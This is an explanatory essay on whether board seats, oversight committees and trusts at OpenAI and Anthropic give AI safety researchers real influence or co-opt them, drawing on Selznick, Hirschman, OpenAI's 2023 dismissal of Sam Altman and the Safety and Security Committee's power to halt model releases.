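# Whether company board seats give academic safety researchers influence or co-opt them

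## What are these board seats, and what would count as influence or co-optation?

Several AI safety researchers hold or have held seats on the boards, board committees and oversight trusts of the companies that build the most capable AI. Supporters say the seats let these researchers delay risky launches and shape company policy. Critics say the seats make the companies look trustworthy and keep the researchers quiet.

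AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through malfunction, through misuse or because a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Safety researchers work in universities, nonprofit institutes, government agencies and AI companies. Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. These companies still decide for themselves much of what matters for safety, including when a model is ready for release, how long to test it and how much to spend on guarding it against theft.

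The board of directors of such a company chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. In explaining its own structure, Anthropic noted that stockholders normally elect directors, can remove them and are the only people who can sue them, and that directors often receive part or all of their pay in stock. These arrangements push a board towards the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic was worried about externalities, the harms that a deal between two parties does to people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. The harm from a badly tested AI model could fall mostly on people who own no stock in the company that made it.

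Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic judged that this form was not enough, because it lets directors weigh the public interest without giving the public a way to hold them accountable. Putting a safety researcher on the board, or giving one a say in who sits there, is an attempt to make up for that lack of accountability.

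### The kinds of seat

A director has a vote, legal duties to the organisation and, under the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a right to inspect its books. But a board acts by majority, so a lone safety researcher can argue, ask for documents and vote no, yet can't stop a decision without support from colleagues.

A board committee is a smaller group of directors that handles a subject for the full board, and its power depends on the authority the board gives it. Zico Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in August 2024. OpenAI (2024) described the committee's job at the time as making recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose projects it was to examine. The SSC, which Kolter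 chairs, can now require delays to releases, so a seat on it carries much more power than it did in 2024. A seat with that authority may well give a director more influence over a launch than an ordinary vote on the full board.

Trustees, as the term is used here, sit outside the company and elect directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has trustees who own no Anthropic shares and elect part of the company's board. A trustee who objects to a planned launch has no vote on it. Together, the trustees can replace directors they have elected, but this is drastic and probably slow. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or its ordinary commercial strategy.

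A board observer may attend board meetings and speak, but has no vote. Observers can learn a great deal, though the directors can usually ask them to leave the room for a sensitive item. Unpaid advisers have even less power. They see what the company chooses to show them, and the company can ignore their advice or dissolve the advisory panel.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Since October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI, while a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, has run the business. Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend. The OpenAI Foundation has since made him a director of the nonprofit, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. He can therefore vote on how the nonprofit uses its control,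 but can only listen and speak at OpenAI Group's board meetings. How much influence this gives him depends on which board decides the questions he cares about.

### The people

| Person | Seat | Dates | Home institution at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Director, OpenAI | 2017–2021 | Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation |
| Tasha McCauley | Director, OpenAI | 2018–2023 | None in academia; technology entrepreneur |
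| Helen Toner | Director, OpenAI | 2021–2023 | Georgetown University |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee, Anthropic | 2023 | RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee, Anthropic | 2023–2024 | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded |
| Zico Kolter | Director, OpenAI; chair of the SSC | Since August 2024 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Paul Christiano | Director, OpenAI Foundation; member of the SSC; observer, OpenAI Group | Appointed after October 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US Department of Commerce |

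"Academic" describes this group only loosely. Only Kolter and Toner held university posts, and Toner's was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which does policy research. The others came from nonprofits, business or government. Of Anthropic's five initial trustees, Matheny and Christiano led research organisations, while Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson ran charities.

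A board member's home institution matters because it determines what that person risks losing. A tenured professor who resigns from a board keeps a salary, a laboratory and a platform. Someone at a nonprofit may depend on donors who have opinions about the company or have invested in it. Professors can also have business ties. OpenAI listed Kolter as Chief Expert at the engineering firm Bosch and as Chief Technical Advisor at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup.

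A government post brings a different complication. Christiano had worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, and when he joined the board, the OpenAI Foundation said that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal is proper, but it means the seat took an experienced evaluator away from outside scrutiny of every company's models, a loss to weigh against whatever he achieves on the board.

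### Co-optation

Co-optation, the critics' charge, is a term from the sociology of organisations. The American sociologist Philip Selznick defined it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) as taking new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its stability or existence. He was studying the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop a poor region of the South. The Authority had to deal with powerful local interests, and its doctrine was to work through state and local bodies.

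Selznick found two kinds of co-optation under that doctrine. The first, formal co-optation, involved local citizens, whom the Authority drew into voluntary associations and committees that helped carry out its programmes. This gave it access to farmers and an appearance of democratic participation, but the citizens had little say over policy. They shared the public responsibility for power and the work that goes with it, while the Authority kept the power. In the second, informal co-optation, an organisation gives up real power without publicly acknowledging it. The Authority left much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their ally the Farm Bureau, a strong farmers' lobby, and these partners moved the agency away from some of its original aims.

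An openly announced board seat for an AI safety researcher is more like a place on the citizens' committees than the quiet deal with the Farm Bureau. That similarity justifies suspicion but little more, because a director has a legal vote and the Tennessee farmers on those committees had no comparable power.

Later writers have made Selznick's idea more like a theory of bargaining. Kruck and Zangl (2019), in *Trading privileges for support*, apply it to how established states make room for rising ones in international institutions. They define co-optation as existing leaders sharing "either the exercise or the burden of power, or both". They treat it as an unequal trade in which the stronger side grants privileges, the weaker side gives support, and the gap between them narrows without closing. For example, after the 2008 financial crisis the G7 countries raised the G20, which included Brazil,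 India and China, to a forum for heads of government. The newcomers endorsed the forum and pledged money to contain the crisis, while the G7 continued to meet.

Two distinctions in Kruck and Zangl carry over to companies. A privilege may be procedural, meaning a say in how the institution makes policy, or substantive, such as a tax exemption. Support may be specific, meaning a task done in return, or diffuse, meaning general loyalty to the institution. A researcher's board seat is a procedural privilege. The company may want expert judgement in return, which is specific support, but it also stands to gain diffuse support when a respected potential critic is seen to belong.

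Kruck and Zangl also hold that strategic co-optation happens only in response to a fundamental challenge. Leaders may face a threat to their authority, or they may lack the expertise or credibility to govern well and bring in people who have it. The second motive complicates the critics' account, because a company that needs help with a hard technical problem and a company that needs protection from criticism would both appoint the same well-regarded researcher, often at the same time.

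Some statistical evidence supports Selznick's claim that outsiders can change an organisation. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an article on networks of public bodies, used performance data from 500 organisations over five years to argue that outside partners can shift an organisation's actions in favour of its better-off clients. But partners like the Farm Bureau had members, money and political allies, whereas a lone scientist brings a reputation, technical knowledge and the ability to resign publicly. It therefore seems unsafe to infer from Selznick's farm lobby that any outsider who joins an organisation will change it.

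Selznick's term includes cases in which the newcomers gain real power. Critics of the AI companies use it in a narrower sense that is more useful here. They mean bringing a possible critic inside an organisation so that the organisation gains support or quiet without giving up real power. Influence is a change in what a company does that would not have happened without the person in the seat.

### Voice and exit

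The economist Albert Hirschman supplied another pair of terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). A director who votes against a launch uses voice, and one who resigns over it uses exit. Voice is more effective when listeners believe the speaker might leave, but someone who leaves at the first disappointment gives it no time to work. Loyalty keeps people in an organisation long enough to argue for change, but it can also keep them there long after arguing has stopped helping.

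Hirschman described how an organisation can make dissent harmless without silencing it. In Lyndon Johnson's administration, officials who doubted the Vietnam War became recognised in-house dissenters. Colleagues listened politely but discounted what they said because it was predictable. The dissenters could feel that they had done their duty while the war continued.

He also noticed that leaving does not always free a person from the harm. A customer who gives up a bad brand of toaster is rid of it, but an official who quits a government bent on a disastrous war must still live through the war. Such people are inclined to stay, and as things get worse, they can more easily persuade themselves that their presence is needed, although that may be exactly when a public resignation would count most. A researcher who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic is in much the same position, since resigning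 from a board gives no protection from what the company builds.

### Five tests

Whether a particular seat brought influence, co-optation or some of each turns on five questions.

1. Did a decision change? The company must have done something different: postponed a launch, added a round of testing, adopted a rule and kept to it. A respectful hearing does not count.
2. Would it have changed anyway? Companies postpone products because of software faults, shortages of computing power, nervous lawyers and rivals' timetables. Only the part of the change that depended on the person in the seat is influence.
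3. Did the holder learn what was needed in time? A vote on a launch is worth little to a director who hears of the launch afterwards, or who sees the test results on the morning of the meeting.
4. Did the company gain credibility, with regulators, courts, customers or the scientists it hopes to hire? Nothing is wrong with that in itself, because a committee that can stop a launch ought to reassure people. The trouble starts when the reassurance is larger than the power behind it.
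5. Did the holder say less in public? The comparison is with what the same person wrote and said about the company, and about companies like it, before taking the seat.

Confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether a director changed a decision. Directors owe their organisation a duty of loyalty that includes keeping the board's business private, and boards seldom publish their minutes. Companies announce the models they release but rarely disclose that they delayed one. Directors are not free to say that they lost an argument, and when they win one, the company normally presents the result as its own plan. A director can also have influence before a proposal reaches a meeting, because managers may drop it if they expect that director to object, which leaves no vote or memo as evidence.

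It is even harder to tell whether the decision would have changed anyway. Full minutes would show who argued for a delay, but not what the board would have decided with someone else in the researcher's seat. Some evidence can come from how a rival without such a seat handled a similar release, or from comparing the same company before and after an appointment, though much else will have changed too.

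Credibility and silence, by contrast, leave public traces in press releases, court filings and a researcher's list of publications. Accounts of what happened in a boardroom tend to emerge when relations break down and someone resigns, loses the seat or testifies under oath. The public record is therefore biased towards a finding of co-optation, and the absence of any known veto is only weak evidence that the seat-holders never changed anything. That absence is not evidence for the seats' defenders either, because a company that wants credit for giving researchers real power could publish the occasions on which they used it afterwards.

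A company can be influenced by a researcher and also co-opt them. Suppose a professor on a safety committee persuades a company to spend two more weeks testing one model, and the tests reveal a fault that the company then fixes. For years afterwards, the company cites the professor's presence to regulators while keeping every larger decision to itself, and the professor, anxious to keep being heard, stops writing about the company. The professor may have given up public criticism in exchange for a private hearing. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much the fault mattered and what the public would otherwise have learned. The Tennessee Valley Authority made a similar trade when it gave up part of its programme to win the farm interests' support.

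## What did OpenAI's first safety-minded directors achieve?

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, when it was a small nonprofit laboratory. At the same time, Open Philanthropy, which he ran, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner joined that year. In 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Much of what outsiders can know about safety-minded directors at a frontier AI company comes from that dismissal, because it led to an investigation and several of the directors later testified about it under oath.

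### The seat that came with a grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the deal on a web page that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. The grant paid $10 million a year for three years, but Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky would oversee that work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

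Open Philanthropy also had goals that had little to do with a board vote, and it could achieve much of what it wanted without OpenAI doing anything differently. It hoped to get to know leading researchers, learn which efforts might reduce risk, and make safety research more respectable as a career. It thought that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI could well be extraordinarily important, and a funder with close ties to the laboratory would be better placed to react.

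The grant could also make OpenAI more respectable. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, what it gained must be Open Philanthropy's public backing for its claim to be a safety venture. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Later evidence weakens the premise about the money. In 2026, at the trial of co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's nonprofit purpose, Altman testified that OpenAI had raised just under $50 million in 2018, about half its target, and had very little money to operate on (Lopatto and Field, 2026). An instalment of $10 million would have been about a fifth of the amount raised. OpenAI probably wanted the cash as well as the endorsement, so the seat looks more like something Open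 Philanthropy bought than like cover OpenAI sought. Open Philanthropy proposed the arrangement after OpenAI approached it about funding for safety research.

Open Philanthropy promised to review its OpenAI grant informally every year and in more depth after three years. The first question for these reviews was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities or to changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking. Open Philanthropy appears never to have published an answer. Karnofsky came closest in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, recorded before the 2023 crisis. He rejected the charge that the grant had done net harm and said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and had brought benefits. But in defending the grant, he did not name a decision that his involvement had changed.

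Confidentiality may explain the lack of public evidence about Karnofsky's influence on the board, but outsiders still can't assess it. The biggest decision of his tenure came in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky may have resisted this, improved the terms, or thought it the best way to pay for computing power, but the public record doesn't show which.

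Unlike later outside directors, Karnofsky had good ways of finding out what was happening at OpenAI. Besides making weekly visits, he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, as the grant page disclosed. In 2021 the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and these ties became a potential conflict of interest. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, left OpenAI's board because of it.

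Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, readers worked out from OpenAI's website that Karnofsky had left, and one found it "pretty wild" that a seat so central to the grant had changed hands. The $30 million grant had secured one person a few years on the board but gave the funder no lasting right to a seat.

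### What the later board did not know

Toner joined a board of nine. Three were executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who in 2023 also took on OpenAI's work on controlling more powerful future systems. In a recorded deposition described by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, the outside director Tasha McCauley told the jury she had joined believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. But that structure could only work if the company's leaders kept the board informed.

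The best-known case in which the directors were not kept informed is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, since she was used to the board being poorly informed, but it helped convince her that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about not being told beforehand. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children, so she was hardly a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But she had also sent Altman a warm message after his dismissal, and her account matches Toner's on this point.

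Someone decided that the release of ChatGPT was too minor to mention to the board, and the directors had no part in that judgement. The omission may have been innocent. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, and its staff did not foresee how popular it would become. Managers who thought they were putting out a demonstration may not have thought of the board.

The early test of GPT-4 in India was more serious because it involved a missed safety check. OpenAI had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release, and Microsoft gave users in India a version of GPT-4 before the panel had approved it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a news report from the trial, counts the episode among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman, though Microsoft may deserve more of the blame. The directors could not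 enforce a review process if nobody told them when a model was released without it.

The launch of GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI announced in November 2023, led to a sharper dispute over the facts. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented what OpenAI's lawyers said about the launch. Sutskever had made a similar charge in a memo to the outside directors, where he wrote that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether the company's lawyer Jason Kwon thought the model needed to go before the safety panel. Musk's lawyers deposed Sutskever in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he told OpenAI's lawyer that he had heard the story from Murati, had never asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether the model had gone through the panel or whether Altman had wanted it to.

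David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, then told the jury that no board should accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and lies about whether one is needed. That principle seems right, but Schizer was assuming the facts as Musk's lawyer described them, and Sutskever's evidence does not establish those facts.

Toner's wider complaint was that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She gave her fullest account before the trial in a 2024 interview on The TED AI Show, a podcast. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* quoted her as saying that this made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests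 in young companies. At the trial, Altman said that he had held the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and had never received money from it. His reply addresses the suspicion that he profited, but not the complaint that he failed to inform the board.

Some of the directors' ignorance was perhaps avoidable. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he did not think she attended every meeting in person. He said both seemed to have some familiarity with the company's operations, though he found it hard to judge. Directors have a right to inspect the company's books, and they can also try a product themselves. One outside tester, alarmed at what an early version of GPT-4 would do, urged a director to try it. But directors cannot ask for the paperwork on a test they don't know about,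 and those who have other jobs and visit a few times a year will usually depend on what managers choose to tell them.

### How the directors lost

The directors had a strong legal position because the nonprofit's board controlled all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm, and investors had no vote on the board. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with him. Three outside directors left during 2023, reducing the board to six. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, then made up a majority of four.

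According to Toner, the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. The outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by a form of disappearing email, with screenshots mostly from Murati. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". The secrecy protected the plan but meant nobody checked the memo properly. It named people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so.

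On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman at a virtual meeting. It also removed Brockman as a director, and he quit the company in protest, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) recounts. Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they told him it was too late to stop it.

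From then on the directors depended on people who had no obligation to stay. Murati became interim chief executive. The case against Altman had included her own screenshots, but she wanted him back. She testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees began to resign.

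The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That view is defensible, since a charity founded to make AI safe has no duty to survive in all circumstances. But it was never going to win over employees whose work, pay and shares depended on the company. Sutskever himself thought that letting the company be destroyed was definitely not consistent with the mission at that moment.

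Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied much of its computing power, then made it much easier for the employees to leave. After the dismissal, it announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported, and it proposed to take in other OpenAI employees too. People who resign in protest normally risk their income and abandon their projects. OpenAI's staff could now threaten to move together to a richer company and continue the same work under the same boss, and most of them signed a letter doing so. If they had left, the directors would have kept OpenAI's models and name but had few people able to use them.

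Investors had no vote, but they had similar leverage because OpenAI needed far more money for computing power, and only large investors could provide it. The crisis also put a planned sale of employees' shares to investors in doubt, so staff who might have had no opinion of Altman as a manager had a financial reason to want him back.

Over the weekend the directors also spoke with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have given the board managers it trusted more on safety, but it is hard to see why employees in revolt would have stayed to work for a rival.

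Then Sutskever changed sides. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he signed the employees' petition, said he regretted taking part in the board's actions and voted to reinstate Altman. With Altman and Brockman off the board, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four remaining directors. They could have kept refusing to reinstate Altman, but they no longer had a workable way to run the company without him.

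Four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the old board with one vetted with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft's position around OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them". The directors still achieved something, because Altman returned without his board seat and regained it only in March 2024, after an outside investigation.

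### The investigation and the trial

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary of the firm's findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had accurately stated their reasons in public, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns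 about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

Taylor cited the finding about safety when he responded to Toner's 2024 interview. It is strong evidence against any suggestion that the directors were stopping a dangerous product, but it conflicts less with Toner's actual complaint, which was that the board could not rely on Altman's account of the company's safety processes. A part-time board that learns about those processes mainly from the chief executive cannot oversee safety once it stops trusting him, whether or not any particular product is dangerous.

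Without the full text, it is hard to judge how much weight the review deserves. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that restored Altman, so they had reason to hope the investigation would support it. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Zilis testified that her main concern about the aftermath was that, in her view, the firm had not told the public what really happened.

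Sworn testimony at the trial supported much of the directors' account. Toner attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than to a single act. McCauley described lies, complaints from senior staff and resistance to oversight. She also said that, during a dispute over a paper in which Toner had criticised OpenAI, Altman misled another director into thinking that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Murati, who did not support the dismissal, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). In her view, problems with his management continued after his return.

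Sutskever also stood by his criticism, telling the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI. He had founded a competing company by then, which might be a reason to discount his testimony, but he also still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose from damaging it.

His evidence about procedure hurt the directors. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. He had completely believed Murati's stories, including one about why Altman had left an earlier job, and had not thought to check them with the people involved. He said no new facts had changed his view of Altman, but he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters in such cases. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided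 with OpenAI, but the jury was deciding Musk's claims about the company's charitable purpose, not whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

### Powerless, badly used or cut short?

The seats carried some power. In November 2023, four directors removed OpenAI's chief executive in an afternoon, and it took a staff revolt and an offer from Microsoft to reverse the decision. But the directors could not make it last. Boards of ordinary companies dismiss chief executives fairly often, and the decision usually holds because large investors, or at least the other senior managers, support it. OpenAI's board existed partly to overrule investors when the mission required it, so it could not count on their support for the dismissal. The structure protected the directors' votes from investors, but the organisation still depended on investors' money.

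The directors also used their power badly, which probably affected the outcome. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and other senior people had complained about him too, so the staff's loyalty to him was not certain. If the directors had secured Murati's support beforehand, checked the memo with the people it named and given the staff a concrete reason for removing him, some employees might have waited before threatening to leave. Several of these steps would have risked a leak, which the directors had reason to fear because their majority was narrow and had only recently become possible. But secrecy before the vote does not explain why they had so little to tell employees after it. A better-prepared board might have succeeded, perhaps by negotiating Altman's departure instead of announcing it. It might still have lost, given what Microsoft could offer and how much many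 employees stood to gain from the company carrying on as before.

It's harder to argue that the directors had real influence over OpenAI until one failed decision ended it, because there is very little sign that they changed what the company did before November 2023. No public account describes a launch that they delayed. They complained angrily about ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that anyone changed course. Toner testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety panel became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors' questions may have been part of the reason, or the staff may simply have gained experience. Sutskever certainly shaped OpenAI's research, but he did so as chief scientist and would have done so without a board seat.

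The directors' departure may have weakened later safety work. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as their predecessors. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team, which studied readiness for very capable AI, and a larger team working on how to keep such systems under human control. Toner and McCauley probably could not have prevented that, since there is no record of them overruling management on how to staff research.

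Sam Altman's failed dismissal may have changed OpenAI more than the directors' ordinary meetings did. In March 2024 the company tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added board committees, and in May it created a safety committee. OpenAI was growing so fast that it would probably have adopted some of these measures eventually, but the crisis seems to have sped them up. Toner and McCauley were no longer on the board to see whether the measures worked, and they went on to argue for government regulation instead.

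## Can OpenAI's safety committee stop a launch, and has it done so?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the authority to stop a launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay and met no resistance. No one has shown that the safety-minded directors who served before 2024 did as much. Outsiders still don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. OpenAI's worst known safety failure, in July 2026, happened during an internal test, mostly through a model the company never meant to launch.

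### From advisory panel to oversight committee

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024, when it announced that it had started training its next frontier model. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reported that four directors led the committee: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* reported that employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security, also sat on it. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety practices and make recommendations, and the board would then decide which to adopt. It had no power over any launch, and Altman and the employees on it were in effect reviewing their own work.

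One of its recommendations was to make the committee more independent. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become a board oversight committee led by Kolter, who had joined the board in August. Its other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee would approve the criteria a model had to meet before launch.

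OpenAI also gave the SSC authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but said the committee would use this power "along with the full board". That left it unclear whether the committee's four directors could delay a launch by themselves or needed the rest of the board to agree. The committee had by then reviewed the safety results for o1, a new model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI did not mention any change the committee had asked for.

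### The powers on paper

The committee's powers became much clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI made a series of commitments so that the attorneys general of Delaware and California would not oppose its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but dropped the idea after both officials intervened. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments most fully, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains similar terms.

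Under these agreements, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not of the business, OpenAI Group. It oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, through measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. Without that provision, the committee would have had to let through any model that passed the company's tests, even if the tests were poor.

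OpenAI Group is a separate company with its own board, so a committee of the Foundation has no automatic authority over its managers. The memorandum therefore committed the two organisations to sign a contract giving the SSC, consistent with existing practice, "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. Kolter likewise told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed authority the committee already had. Their main effect was probably to make that authority harder to take away.

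Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests. Under the agreements, however, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers SSC members. A director who voted for a launch because a delay would cost the company a billion dollars would be breaking the rule.

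This duty is unusually strict, but it would be hard to enforce. A director who wants to launch can nearly always find a reason that refers to the mission, such as that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Some directors would sincerely believe that, and a court would have trouble telling them apart from directors who were motivated by revenue.

The chair of the SSC must be a member of the Foundation's board but not of OpenAI Group's. The chair may attend all of the Group's board and committee meetings and must receive any information about safety and security that the Group's directors receive.

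### Who could overrule the committee

Nothing in the agreements lets OpenAI's managers or OpenAI Group's board overrule the SSC. But the Foundation's board gave the committee its authority through a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, and a board can normally amend such a resolution or change a committee's members. The memorandum requires the Foundation to notify California's attorney general before any material change to the SSC's authority, but not to obtain consent. Abolishing the power to halt releases would presumably break OpenAI's promise that the committee will keep it, and California could take that dispute to court. Replacing a stubborn member with a more compliant one would be much harder to challenge.

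In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. If the SSC halted a valuable launch and the Foundation's board reconsidered the decision, almost everyone voting would also be a director of the company whose launch was halted.

The attorneys general had foreseen this problem and required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, counting Kolter, not sit on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was still the only Foundation director not on the Group's board, with the deadline about a month away.

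Paul Christiano's appointment, which came after that complaint, appears to meet the requirement. He is a director of the OpenAI Foundation but only an observer at OpenAI Group. Kolter also observes the Group's meetings and is a Foundation-only director under the agreements, so observing does not count as serving on the Group's board.

Some doubt remains about the timing and the wording. The appointment had to take effect by late October 2026, and California's memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director who will serve only on that board. If "current" meant someone already on the board in October 2025, appointing a newcomer would not be enough, and an existing director would have had to give up a seat at OpenAI Group. Delaware asked only for two directors who are not on the Group's board. This is the more natural reading of what both states wanted, since a new director can be as independent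 as one who has resigned from the Group. Even so, two directors could not outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

### What counts as "safety and security"?

OpenAI has published neither the 2024 resolution nor the contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. It has not publicly explained how it defines "safety and security", the phrase that both the approval right and the mission-only duty depend on. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety matter, but it is less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval to cut safety staff, start a risky training run or sign a military contract. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

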